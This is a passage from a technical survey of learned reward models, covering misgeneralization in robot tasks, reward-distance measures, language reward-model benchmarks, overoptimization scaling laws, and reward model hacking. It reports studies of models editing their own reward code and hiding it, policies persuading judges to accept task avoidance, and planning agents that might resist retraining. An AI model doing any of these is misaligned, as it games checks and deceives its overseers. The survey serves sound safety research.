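| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The reward models themselves were wrong. In the feeding task, the model gave an average score of 277 to the policy trained on its scores and 124 to the policy trained on the intended reward, which was much more successful.

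The feeding error came from a gap in the training data, since the spoon approached the mouth from the front in most runs. Suppose the score is minus the spoon's distance from the mouth in centimetres. That distance could be absolute, or it could be signed, with positions behind the mouth counted as negative. Both versions give −10 when the spoon is 10 cm in front of the mouth and 0 when it reaches the mouth. At 10 cm behind the mouth, the absolute distance still gives −10, but the signed distance gives +10. The learned model followed the signed distance, so it scored moving the spoon behind the person's head higher than feeding them.

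In the reaching task, the model scored a folded arm below a successful reach, but it scored a folded arm that was spinning very fast above both. In the training data, faster joints went with slightly higher reward, so the model learned a small positive weight for speed. The spinning arm moved so much faster than anything in the data that speed dominated its score despite the small weight.

Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint angles and speeds, greatly improved the reaching policy. It did not help with feeding, because the model needed the misleading feature, the distance to the mouth.

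Leaving out a relevant input caused a different failure. When Tien and colleagues hid the food from the reward model, the resulting policy brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. It succeeded in 4.0% of attempts, compared with 97.3% when the reward model had all the relevant inputs. A policy trained on the intended reward succeeded 99.0% of the time without seeing the food, so the food's position was needed to learn the reward but not to do the task. The same problem could occur if a planning agent's predicted states omit something people care about.

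### Four kinds of unvisited state

Training data help more with some unvisited states than with others.

| State | Example | What the training data contain |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to visited states | The diamond is one tile away from its position in a training clip | Many close examples |
| A new combination of familiar features | A diamond and a rock are in the goal area together | Examples of each feature, but not of the combination |
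| Reachable only by a much more capable policy | A software agent completes a project that no earlier agent could finish | Few or no examples |
| Impossible | A robot teleports across a room | No examples |

Ordinary test accuracy is good evidence of a reward model's reliability only on states similar to visited ones. In the diamond and rock example, the model can score a new combination wrongly even if it scores both objects perfectly on their own.

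The training comparisons usually come from policies that existed when developers collected them, so they include little behavior that only a more capable policy could produce. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how a fixed reward model's errors grow during training because the policy moves away from the data. A planning agent can move outside the data in a single step by considering a plan that no policy has carried out. People may also struggle to judge the results of such plans, so collecting more comparisons would not necessarily help.

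A reward model may have to score impossible states, even though the agent will never reach them, because the agent's world model can generate them by mistake. In *DreamTrue*, for example, some generated videos showed completed tasks despite failed grasps. A high score for such an outcome may lead the agent to choose a plan that will fail.

### Measuring the distance between reward functions

In a simulated task, researchers know the intended reward function and can test a learned one by training a policy on it. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) points out that this can miss serious errors. Suppose a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the learned function ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A, so the test finds no problem. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the state the user likes least.

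They propose comparing the functions directly, with a measure called Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). It has to ignore differences that do not affect behaviour. Multiplying all rewards by 2, for example, doesn't change which policy is best. Neither does potential shaping, which adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from state s to s′. Here Φ assigns a number to each state, and γ is again the discount. The agent receives a bonus for entering a state and pays it back on leaving.

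EPIC first removes any shaping by replacing each reward R(s, a, s′) with

R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where the capital letters stand for randomly drawn states and actions. Shaping adds γΦ(s′) to the first term but subtracts the same amount from γR(s′, A, S′), so the two cancel. The other terms cancel Φ(s) and any constant in the same way. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted functions over a chosen set of transitions, and converts it to a distance:

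distance = √((1 − ρ)/2).

Equivalent functions have a distance of 0, uncorrelated functions about 0.71, and exact opposites 1. A correlation of 0.98 gives 0.1.

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits the regret of a policy trained on the learned function. As with the earlier regret bounds, this holds only if the chosen transitions cover those made by the best policy under each function. *STARC* (2023) later proved that measures of this type are not sound under a stricter definition, which compares regret with the gap between the best and worst policies.

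A reward function can closely match the intended reward on test transitions and still produce a poor policy if those transitions miss important states. Gleave and colleagues tested one such function, called Mirage, on a task of steering around a wall to a goal. Mirage equals the intended reward everywhere except near one rarely visited state, where it gives a higher reward than the goal. On transitions from an expert policy, Mirage's distance from the intended reward was 0.00005, compared with 0.1 for a model trained on comparisons. Yet the policy trained on Mirage had an average return of −30.4, while the one trained on the comparison model had −5.57. When the test data mixed expert and random behaviour, it included the misleading state, and Mirage's distance rose to 0.397. Gleave and colleagues note that any test that treats the reward function as a black box is informative only about the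 transitions it includes.

### Why scores for impossible transitions can mislead

To remove shaping, EPIC pairs states at random, so it needs rewards for moving directly between states that may be far apart. Gleave and colleagues included such transitions deliberately, because a transition that is impossible in one environment might be possible in another. But *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) points out that a learned model is likely to give arbitrary rewards to impossible transitions, such as a home robot teleporting across a room.

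Their alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), uses a model of the environment to choose plausible next states. They compared the two measures in a version of the reaching task, using transitions from random actions.

| Reward function | EPIC distance from intended reward | DARD distance from intended reward | Return of policy trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written: correct for possible transitions, random for impossible ones | 0.529 | 0 | 83.4 |
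| Learned from numerical rewards | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

EPIC ranks the function learned from comparisons as the closest of the three to the intended reward, although its policy performed by far the worst. The hand-written function has a large EPIC distance only because of transitions that never occur. DARD ranks the three functions in the right order.

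In a second task, where the agent avoids bouncing balls, the function learned from numerical rewards had an EPIC distance of 0.690, close to the value for unrelated functions, even though the policy trained on it did well. Wulfe and colleagues then trained the same kind of network on randomly paired states, and the distance fell to 0.014, so the network could score impossible transitions accurately, but only after training on them.

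If a planning agent predicts the future well, it queries the reward model mostly about possible transitions, so DARD is the more relevant measure. If its world model often generates impossible events, such as teleportation, the arbitrary scores those events receive could affect its choice of plan. DARD also relies on an environment model, and errors in that model can make two reward functions look more similar than they are. It works poorly where neighbouring transitions all have similar rewards, because noise in the scores dominates the comparison.

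### Benchmarks for language reward models

Researchers can rarely calculate the distance between a reward model that scores text and the intended reward function, because no one can write that function down. Most benchmarks instead measure how often the model gives the better response the higher score.

*RewardBench* (2024) pairs each prompt with a chosen and a rejected response, and covers chat, reasoning and safety. Leading models soon reached 95% accuracy on it. *RM-Bench* (2024) tests whether models can recognize the correct response when the styles differ. According to *AdaJudge* (2026), RM-Bench has roughly 1,330 prompts, each with a correct and an incorrect response in three styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed with formatting. Pairing every correct response with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt, and in the hard ones the correct response has the simpler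 style. Even the best of the nearly 40 models tested in 2024 struggled to beat chance when style favoured the wrong response.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) made the task harder in *RewardBench 2* by offering one correct response and three incorrect ones, so random guessing scores 25%. About 70% of the benchmark's 1,865 prompts are previously unpublished questions from real users. They evaluated more than 100 reward models, and leading models scored 20 or more points lower than on the original benchmark. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 had the best average score, 84.1%.

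| Domain | What the reward model must recognize | Top model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | A response without factual errors | 84.6% |
| Precise instructions | A response that obeys a rule, such as avoiding the letter u | 66.3% |
| Math | The correct answer | 77.6% |
| Safety | Whether the response should comply or refuse | 96.7% |
| Focus | A response that stays on topic | 98.4% |
| Ties | That several answers are equally correct | 81.2% |

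The ties score measures both whether a reward model scores every correct answer above every incorrect one and whether the gap between the two groups is larger than the gaps among the correct answers. For example, when a question asks for a colour of the rainbow, the reward model should not strongly prefer red to green.

These scores date from 2025, and general-purpose models have improved since Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.5%. The benchmark is still in use. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), for example, tests language models as judges on five of the benchmark's six domains.

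The low score for precise instructions is a concern for planning because a plan can be good in every way except that it breaks one rule, such as a ban on crossing a value tile. About a third of the time on precise instructions, the top model gave its highest score to a response that broke the rule.

### What changes when the wording changes

A correct ranking is less useful if it depends on details that should not matter. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 kinds of changes to RewardBench's prompts and responses that kept the meaning, or at least should not have changed which response was better. Some added spaces around punctuation, introduced typing errors or paraphrased. Others were more adversarial, such as adding the comment "# bad" to every line of the correct code and "# good" to every line of the incorrect code.

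Wu and colleagues tested ten leading models with between 3 billion and 70 billion parameters, and all types and sizes lost accuracy. In the original benchmark, correct math answers always appeared in a box and incorrect ones under a heading. One change swapped the two formats, and a model's accuracy could then fall from over 95% to 73%. These models had partly learned how correct answers were formatted in the data, much as the feeding robot's model had learned which side of the mouth the spoon came from.

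Averaged over all the changes, the accuracy of a standard reward model trained for the study fell from 93.6% to 78.3% on ordinary chat and from 86.6% to 65.9% on reasoning. Paraphrases alone lowered accuracy by about 5 to 12 points across the four categories. An agent that describes a predicted outcome in text has to choose some wording, so its choice of plan could depend on that wording.

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, edited reasoning problems to see which parts of the input affected the score. Removing the problem statement changed the score little, while changing numbers or disrupting the flow of the reasoning changed it a lot. They conclude that reward models mostly assess whether a solution is coherent, and rely less than expected on understanding the question. If a planning agent puts its goal in the prompt and the predicted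 outcome in the response, such a model might give a high score to a coherent account of the wrong outcome.

Wang and colleagues describe a related failure, in which a valid proof and an entirely fabricated argument receive the same score. *Gaming the Judge* reports that rewritten reasoning similarly misled judges of tool-using agents.

All of these tests change the text of a response, whereas a planning agent must evaluate future states of the world. A model could do well on every benchmark here and still misjudge how bad a flood would be, or do badly at detecting the letter u and still rank the outcomes of major decisions correctly. The robot experiments are closer to planning because the model scores physical states and researchers know the intended reward. But those models were small networks trained from scratch, and may generalize worse than a language model trained on text about floods.

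A more direct test would be to run many plans, including harmful ones, in a simulator and describe the results to a language reward model. Researchers could then compare the model's ranking with the simulator's known rewards. None of the text benchmarks above does this.

### Does benchmark accuracy predict results after optimization?

The evidence is mixed and depends on how developers use the model. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top models of the time, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after reinforcement learning. *RM-Bench*, which controls for style, reported a strong positive correlation between its scores and policy performance.

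Malik and colleagues found that RewardBench 2 scores correlate strongly with the results of best-of-n selection. This is plausible because best-of-n chooses among the policy's ordinary responses, which resemble the benchmark's responses. Reinforcement learning can move the policy much further from those responses. For that use, they describe the scores as a helpful signal but advise against simply choosing the highest-scoring model. Reinforcement learning results could be much worse if the reward model and the policy were built from different families of language models.

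In Tien and colleagues' experiments, small differences in reward model accuracy did not predict which models would produce better policies. Some reward models with 99.5% accuracy on held-out comparisons produced worse policies than models with 98.5%. Both accuracies were measured on behaviour like that in the training data, but the policies' success depended on states outside it. A planner that searches widely similarly depends on reward predictions for states outside the training data.

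### How well can people judge outcomes that have not happened?

Even a reward model that always predicts what people will choose would reproduce their mistakes. Suppose that 80% of the time, people who read descriptions of two outcomes choose the one they would actually prefer. A model that predicts their choices perfectly will also be right 80% of the time. If people's mistakes are independent, collecting more judgments helps, and the majority of three people will be right about 90% of the time. More judgments do not help if everyone makes the same mistake, such as believing that a picture of diamonds shows real ones.

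People are likely to make the same mistakes when they judge hypothetical outcomes. In surveys, people often say they would pay more for something than people pay with real money, which economists call hypothetical bias. People also tend to misjudge how strongly and for how long an event will affect them. A reward model trained on people's judgments of flood descriptions could learn to predict those judgments, which may differ from the ones people would make after living through a flood.

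Simulated outcomes give people more information than descriptions do, but people can judge only what the simulation shows. The judges in *DreamTrue* could describe a video correctly and still be wrong about the outcome, because the video showed a success that would not have happened.

Hypothetical judgments have one advantage, which is that the agent has not yet acted and so cannot have used the action to deceive or pressure the judge. The advantage is smaller if the agent writes the description being judged, because it could leave out whatever the judge would object to.

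Benchmarks provide little evidence about this kind of human error because they tend to use questions whose answers can be checked. For RewardBench 2, programs checked whether responses followed precise instructions, and people verified the math answers by hand. No one can check how bad a future flood would be in either of these ways.

People may also provide too few comparisons of bad outcomes. Tien and colleagues simulated a judge who skipped any pair in which both runs scored below a threshold. The resulting reward model was at least as accurate on the test set as one trained with a perfect judge, but the policy trained on it performed far worse. Real judges might well skip the same comparisons if both options look equally terrible. A current-reward agent would then have unreliable scores for the outcomes it most needs to reject.

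## What happens to the model's errors when a policy is optimized against them?

An agent that picks the highest-scoring of many options tends to pick one that the reward model overrates. This happens even if the model's errors average zero, because overrating an option raises its chance of scoring highest.

### Selecting for score also selects for error

Suppose a language model writes n responses whose quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward model's score is the quality plus an independent error with the same distribution. Best-of-n selection returns the response with the highest score. On average, that response looks like this:

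| n | Score | Quality | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 2.72 |

Half of the winner's score is error because quality and error vary equally. In general, the share of an above-average score that reflects quality is

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error).

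If the errors have a standard deviation of 2, the share is 1/(1 + 4), or one fifth, so a response that scores 5 points above average is probably only about 1 point better than average.

The shortfall matters when an agent compares the top-scoring plan with an option whose value it knows accurately. If asking the user for help is reliably worth 2.5, an agent with 100 plans will usually choose a plan that scores about 3.5 but is worth about 1.8.

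*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) points out that with errors of this kind, expected quality always rises with the score, so more selection brings diminishing returns but never lowers it. If quality falls as selection gets stronger, the errors must have a different distribution or depend on quality.

### Light and heavy tails

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of a value above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. The normal distribution is light-tailed, so values far from the average are extremely rare.

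Suppose quality is still normal, but the probability of an error above x is 1/x² for every x of at least 1. Among 10,000 responses, there is a 63% chance that at least one error exceeds 100, while quality almost always lies between −5 and 5. The highest-scoring response is therefore nearly always the one with the largest error, and its expected quality is close to that of a random response. Among 10 responses, the largest error is usually only a few points, so quality still influences the choice. As the number of responses grows, the expected quality of the chosen response therefore rises at first and then falls back towards the average.

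*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this result. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure becomes unreliable once it becomes a target. If the errors are independent of quality and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the average quality of responses that score above a threshold approaches the average quality of all responses as the threshold rises.

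They also prove that a KL penalty may not help. In the example, one response in a million has an error above 1,000. Suppose a new policy produces such responses 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like the old one. Its average reward rises by at least 10, but its KL divergence from the old policy is only about 0.08, less than the divergence from choosing the better of two responses. With errors above a million, the policy needs only one such response in 100,000 for the same gain, and the divergence falls to about 0.00015. Some policies therefore have arbitrarily high reward and almost no divergence but are no better than the old policy. Training might not find them, and Kwa and colleagues think reward and divergence are more likely to both grow.

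If the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, weakening the KL penalty increases expected quality without limit, provided quality itself has no upper limit.

However, independence is a strong assumption. In another of their examples, quality is normal with standard deviation 1. Responses with quality between −1 and 1 have normal errors with standard deviation 2, and the model scores all other responses perfectly. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. But a response can score above 6 either because its quality is above 6 or because its quality is between −1 and 1 and it has a large positive error. The first has a probability of about one in a billion, and the second is about a million times as likely. However high the threshold, almost all the responses that score above it have a quality of at most 1.

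Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each model and used the larger one to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The scores were mostly consistent with light tails, although the larger model's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. This suggests the errors are light-tailed too, but extreme errors could be too rare to appear in samples of this size.

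A reward with an upper limit cannot have this problem, but the limit can introduce a different error. If a developer caps a stock-trading agent's reward in both directions, the agent has no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

### The gold-model experiments

Gao and colleagues ran the experiments that most later work builds on. Measuring overoptimization with human judges would take a very large number of labels, so they replaced the judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used 90% of the labels to train proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each proxy, by best-of-n selection or reinforcement learning, and measured the results with the gold model.

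The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The response with the highest proxy score was "A sponge" out of 10 responses, a remark about stirring liquids out of 30, and a description of a tornado out of 100. Across these three responses, the proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.65 to 0.90, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.15 to −0.34. Results for a single prompt are noisy, though. The response with the highest proxy score out of 30,000 was about potholes, and the gold model scored it slightly above "A sponge".

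To describe the average gold score R, Gao and colleagues fitted one formula for each method. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they are

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β differ between methods and between proxies, and β here is not the strength of the KL penalty. Later papers sometimes misstate the formulas. For example, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) gives a formula for reinforcement learning that has the form Gao and colleagues fitted to best-of-n, with one term in √KL and one in KL.

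The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gold score is α²/(4β). Gao and colleagues show their fitted constants only in graphs, so the values below are illustrative. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the curve peaks at d = 2, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 4, and the gold score there is 1. Best-of-n reaches this divergence at about 150 responses.

| n | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
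| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 150 | 4.02 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1). With α = 1 and β = 0.5, d is about 2.7, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 7.4.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000. They then ran a test with n up to 60,000, and the formula predicted the results well.

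Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the peak came later and was higher. Training on more comparisons also helped, but proxies of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000. A larger language model gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. Adding a KL penalty during reinforcement learning did not improve the gold score at a given divergence. It had much the same effect as stopping early, although this may depend on the training settings.

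Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to reduce it, so the same KL divergence does not mean the same amount of optimization for both methods. The two methods looked more alike on a plot of gold score against proxy score, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

Gao and colleagues think the decline occurs mainly because responses move away from the proxy's training data, into a region where features such as length no longer indicate quality. Kwa and colleagues' results are consistent with this. The reward models they tested appeared to have light tails, and light-tailed errors would not produce a decline if they were independent of quality. They therefore suspect that the errors depend on quality, though they note that the models in the earlier experiments may have had heavier tails.

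The gold model and the proxies share an architecture, so they may share mistakes that the experiment cannot detect. The setup also leaves out cases where people's labels differ from what they want.

### What later work has added

The pattern also appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preference comparisons, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. Correcting for response length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse. According to Wang and colleagues, the decline can begin before training finishes one pass through the data.

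*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives conditions under which selecting outputs too aggressively with an imperfect reward model, as in best-of-n sampling with too large an n, inevitably reduces the intended reward.

Gao and colleagues did not find a clean rule for how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one. In their model, each possible response has an independent, normally distributed reward with standard deviation σ, and any given prompt makes a fraction p of those responses relevant. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K,

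average gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The term in K limits how selective the policy can be. The term in M comes from the data. The M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt, and contain no information about the rest.

Suppose σ is 1, p is 0.01 and M is 300,000, so the data term is ln 6,001, or about 8.7. If K is 4, the gain is at most √8, or about 2.8, and more data would not raise this limit. Once K exceeds 8.7, the limit stays at about 4.2 however far the policy moves. Ten times as many comparisons would raise this limit only to about 4.7.

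Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies with between 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 responses. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A line in ln M explained 99.0%, so the evidence for diminishing returns is stronger than the evidence for the exact shape of the curve. The pattern held for larger proxies and for noisy labels, but the researchers did not test it with human judges or by training a policy.

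They also located each peak using the gold model. A developer who has only the proxy sees its score keep rising and cannot tell from it when the intended reward starts to fall.

A more accurate reward model is not necessarily safer to optimize. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compared models that output only a verdict with models that reason first. The reasoning models were more accurate on fixed test data, but policies trained on their rewards were generally worse, except for the smallest policy tested. One reasoning model, with 4 billion parameters, was a better source of reward after 250 steps of its own training, when its accuracy was 79.2%, than later in the same run, when its accuracy was higher. Larger verdict-only models gave better results, while the benefit of size was less consistent for reasoning models. The researchers also trained the two kinds of model differently,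 so the comparison does not establish that reasoning caused the difference.

### The number of queries is a form of optimization

A planner with query access can score any number of imagined futures before it acts. Drawing n plans from an ordinary policy and carrying out the one with the highest score is best-of-n selection. This selects for the reward model's errors even if the planner's network never changes. Everitt and Hutter's procedure takes the best of all the policies under consideration, so an agent that considers more policies selects more strongly.

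In the worst case, the damage grows with the square root of the number of plans the planner draws. Suppose a reward model has a root-mean-square error of 0.05, all of it on a fraction 3/n of the plans that the policy produces. The error on those plans is then 0.05 × √(n/3), which is about 0.29 for n = 100 and 2.9 for n = 10,000. A planner that draws n plans has about a 95% chance of drawing at least one of these. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) uses a similar construction to prove that best-of-n can have a regret of at least about 0.17 × √n times the reward model's error. The coverage bound for best-of-n allowed the root-mean-square error to grow by a factor of up to √n, and this result shows that growth at that rate can occur.

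A few hundred queries are relatively safe if the plans resemble the reward model's training data. In the worked example, the gold score peaked at about 150 responses and would still be 0.99 at 300. If the errors are independent and light-tailed, a few hundred queries also bring most of the benefit of 10,000. Neither result gives a universal limit, because the gold score may peak much sooner with a small or poorly trained reward model.

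With unlimited search, the outcome depends almost entirely on the kind of error. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, the chosen plan keeps improving slowly. If they are heavy-tailed, its expected quality falls back to the average. With the constants from the example, the best-of-n formula predicts that the winner among about 24 million responses is no better than a random one, and that larger searches pick responses worse than random. But 24 million is 400 times the largest n that Gao and colleagues tested, so the formula may not hold there.

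Planners can reach such numbers quickly, because the number of plans grows exponentially with their length. With ten options at each step, there are 100,000 five-step plans and 10 billion ten-step plans. Many of these pass through the same states, so a planner can find the highest-scoring one without a separate query for each. The effect of optimization depends on how many different plans the planner effectively compares, and querying the same state twice adds nothing. Plans that share states also share errors, so comparing 10 billion plans is not equivalent to comparing 10 billion independent responses.

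Human feedback cannot keep up with this growth. Aouad and colleagues recommend that the divergence limit grow in proportion to ln(pM). Since the divergence of best-of-n is roughly ln n − 1, the number of candidates can grow about as fast as the number of comparisons. By this rule, a planner with ten options per step would need about ten times as many human comparisons for each extra step it looks ahead. The rule assumes independent rewards, so it probably overstates the need when plans overlap, but even a much weaker version would soon require an impractical number of comparisons.

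A planner can also use each score to decide what to try next, in which case the number of queries no longer measures how far it has moved. Kwa and colleagues ran such a search on the larger of their two reward models, changing tokens over 1,000 iterations to increase the reward. A chat model would need about e^1340 samples to produce the search's best sequence by chance, but that sequence's reward was only 2.24, compared with −0.33 for the chat model's ordinary output. The search had moved extremely far from normal text without finding an extreme error. They could test only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences, though, and a capable agent that deliberately looks for errors might find larger ones.

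The direct evidence covers up to 60,000 candidates, each a single response sampled from a language model and judged by another model. None of these experiments tests a planner that uses a learned reward model to score predicted states many steps ahead. The tail measurements also come from text, so they do not include errors in a world model's predictions.

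## Does the reward model itself become the thing the agent exploits?

An agent can exploit its reward model even if its only aim is the one its designers gave it. When it searches for the plan with the highest score, it may find one that the model scores much too highly.

### The argument from a faithful agent

This problem is sometimes called reward model hacking. The argument for taking it seriously starts from generous assumptions:

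- People can judge every outcome correctly, but their judgments cost too much to use for everything the agent does.
- Developers train a reward model on a sample of those judgments and keep retraining it while the agent learns.
- The agent's only objective is a high score from that model.
- The agent can plan, so it can find a sequence of actions that it has never tried.
- The model scores some unfamiliar outcomes wrongly.

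Under these assumptions, the judges are careful and the agent has the intended goal, but a bad result is still possible because the reward model has so many possible inputs. Most of them look nothing like the training data, and at least one may score higher than any outcome people would want. Similarly, when researchers adjust an image to maximize a classifier's output for "Dalmatian", they get a strange pattern rather than a picture of a dog. An agent that plans well would look for the equivalent high-scoring state of the world and then for actions that lead to it. Most such states would probably be bad for people.

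Better planning can make this worse even if the reward model stays the same. Suppose a model correctly scores the grid with one diamond and three rocks, except for one odd arrangement of all four objects in the goal area. It gives that arrangement 6 per step instead of the intended −2. Building the arrangement takes 15 moves. Pushing in the diamond alone takes four moves and then earns 1 per step. Neither plan earns anything until it is complete. An agent that looks ten moves ahead cannot find the odd arrangement, so it pushes in the diamond. An agent that looks 20 moves ahead expects 5 × 6 = 30 from the five steps left after building the odd arrangement and 16 × 1 = 16 from the 16 steps left after pushing in the diamond, so it builds the odd arrangement.

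Retraining would correct this error once people saw the result, but the agent found the plan by prediction, so they would see the result only after the agent had carried it out. In the grid, the loss is a few points. If the plan does irreversible harm the first time, retraining comes too late. A TI-aware agent may also try to prevent the retraining.

One reply is that more capable reward models may become more reliable. They would have to do more than resist small changes to familiar inputs, since the agent looks for the highest score among all the outcomes it can reach. But the model need not be perfect, because the agent will lose little if the model's highest-scoring outcomes are close to the ones people like best. Learned classifiers also work well in many applications despite errors that someone could find.

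A reward model may need considerable foresight to recognize the harm in a clever plan. Developers would then have to ask whether the reward model's reasoning serves the intended goal, as they already do with the agent's.

Another reply is that the failure could be one of inner alignment, the term researchers use for whether a trained system pursues the objective used to train it. The failure could then lie in the training of the reward model, or in the policy and reward model considered as one system. The agent chooses the same plan under either diagnosis.

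A reward model with low average error can still produce a policy with high regret, as the regret bounds showed. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* calls this an error-regret mismatch. These results show that the failure is possible, but not how often a real planner would encounter it.

### Three routes to a higher score

An agent could exploit a reward model by gaming it, by tampering with the reward function, or by tampering with the feedback that retrains it. Current-reward optimization affects these differently.

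| Route | What the agent does | Standard agent | TI-unaware current-reward agent | TI-aware current-reward agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming | Produces an outcome that the model overrates | Has a motive | Has a motive | Has a motive |
| Function tampering | Alters the model or the score it outputs | Has a motive | Has no motive | Has no motive to inflate scores, but may protect the model from correction |
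| Feedback tampering | Influences the judgments that retrain the model | Has a motive | Has no motive | May try to keep the future model like today's |

The entries for tampering still depend on private and state-based rewards. With a learned reward model, a TI-aware agent may have an incentive to elicit human feedback that preserves the model's current errors.

An agent that optimizes its current reward function still has a motive to game the reward model. If the current model scores an outcome at 6 when it should be −2, the agent has an incentive to pursue that outcome. This is true whether or not the agent is TI-aware, because the false score is already part of the current reward function.

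The same behaviour can game the reward model in one system and also tamper with feedback in another. A policy games a frozen model if it gets a high score for a response that gives a false but persuasive account of its own quality. If the response also misleads people whose judgments will train the next model, it can become feedback tampering.

Wang and colleagues divide exploitation into four levels: surface features (such as length), shortcuts in reasoning, blind spots in the evaluator, and the environment through which oversight operates. The first three mostly correspond to gaming, so current-reward optimization would not remove them. Wang and colleagues also warn that when policies and evaluators adapt to each other, they may end up sharing blind spots instead of eliminating them.

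### Evidence from trained language models

Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) summarizes an early demonstration of function tampering by Denison and colleagues, who trained a language model in a series of environments that rewarded increasingly serious forms of cheating. The first rewarded flattering a user's political views. At the end, the researchers gave the model access to a version of its own training code, which they had not trained it to alter.

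The model altered its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14%, and tried to hide this in seven of them. A model trained only to be helpful never altered its reward in 100,000 trials, although the first model's rate would have produced about 137 cases. Training the model not to flatter users substantially reduced the tampering but did not eliminate it.

The setting was artificial, since the researchers deliberately rewarded dishonest behaviour, told the model it was in training and gave it a private space to reason in. Anthropic made no claim about how often models in ordinary use would tamper. The study also concerned reward code that the model could edit, so it does not measure how easily an agent can game a learned reward model.

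More recent experiments test gaming directly. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used a 120-billion-parameter language model as the standard of quality. They trained smaller judges, with 1.7 billion to 14 billion parameters, on its scores, then used those judges to supply the rewards for training policies.

Judges that gave a score without reasoning first led to the familiar overoptimization. Policies trained with reasoning judges appeared to do much better, and the large model also gave them high scores. But when Liu and colleagues read the responses, they found that the policies had learned to avoid the task and persuade the judge that this was appropriate, even though the researchers had already added a rule to the judges' instructions to discourage adversarial responses.

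The responses also misled GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training. On a creative-writing benchmark that GPT-4.1 judged, an 8-billion-parameter policy won about 90% of comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash, a much stronger model. This is an example of the shared mistakes that the gold-model experiments could not detect, so a second automated judge may not reveal that a policy is exploiting its reward model.

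*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports a similar failure in agents that revise their own instructions. Some revisions matched the judge's phrasing and raised the score without adding anything meaningful. The judge agreed exactly with human labels 80% of the time on the 15 directories used to tune it, but only 51.9% on the full set of 54 software repositories.

### Which errors does a policy find first?

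A judge may have a serious flaw that training never exploits, because the policy never produces the response that would reveal it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested a simple way to predict which flaw a policy will exploit first. For each kind of bad response, they calculated

exposure = responses per training step × probability that the policy produces it × probability that the judge accepts it.

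With 256 responses per step, a bad response that the policy produces 3% of the time and the judge accepts 60% of the time has an exposure of about 4.6 accepted responses per step. One that the policy produces 1% of the time and the judge accepts 90% of the time has an exposure of about 2.3. The policy should learn to exploit the first kind sooner, even though the second fools the judge more often.

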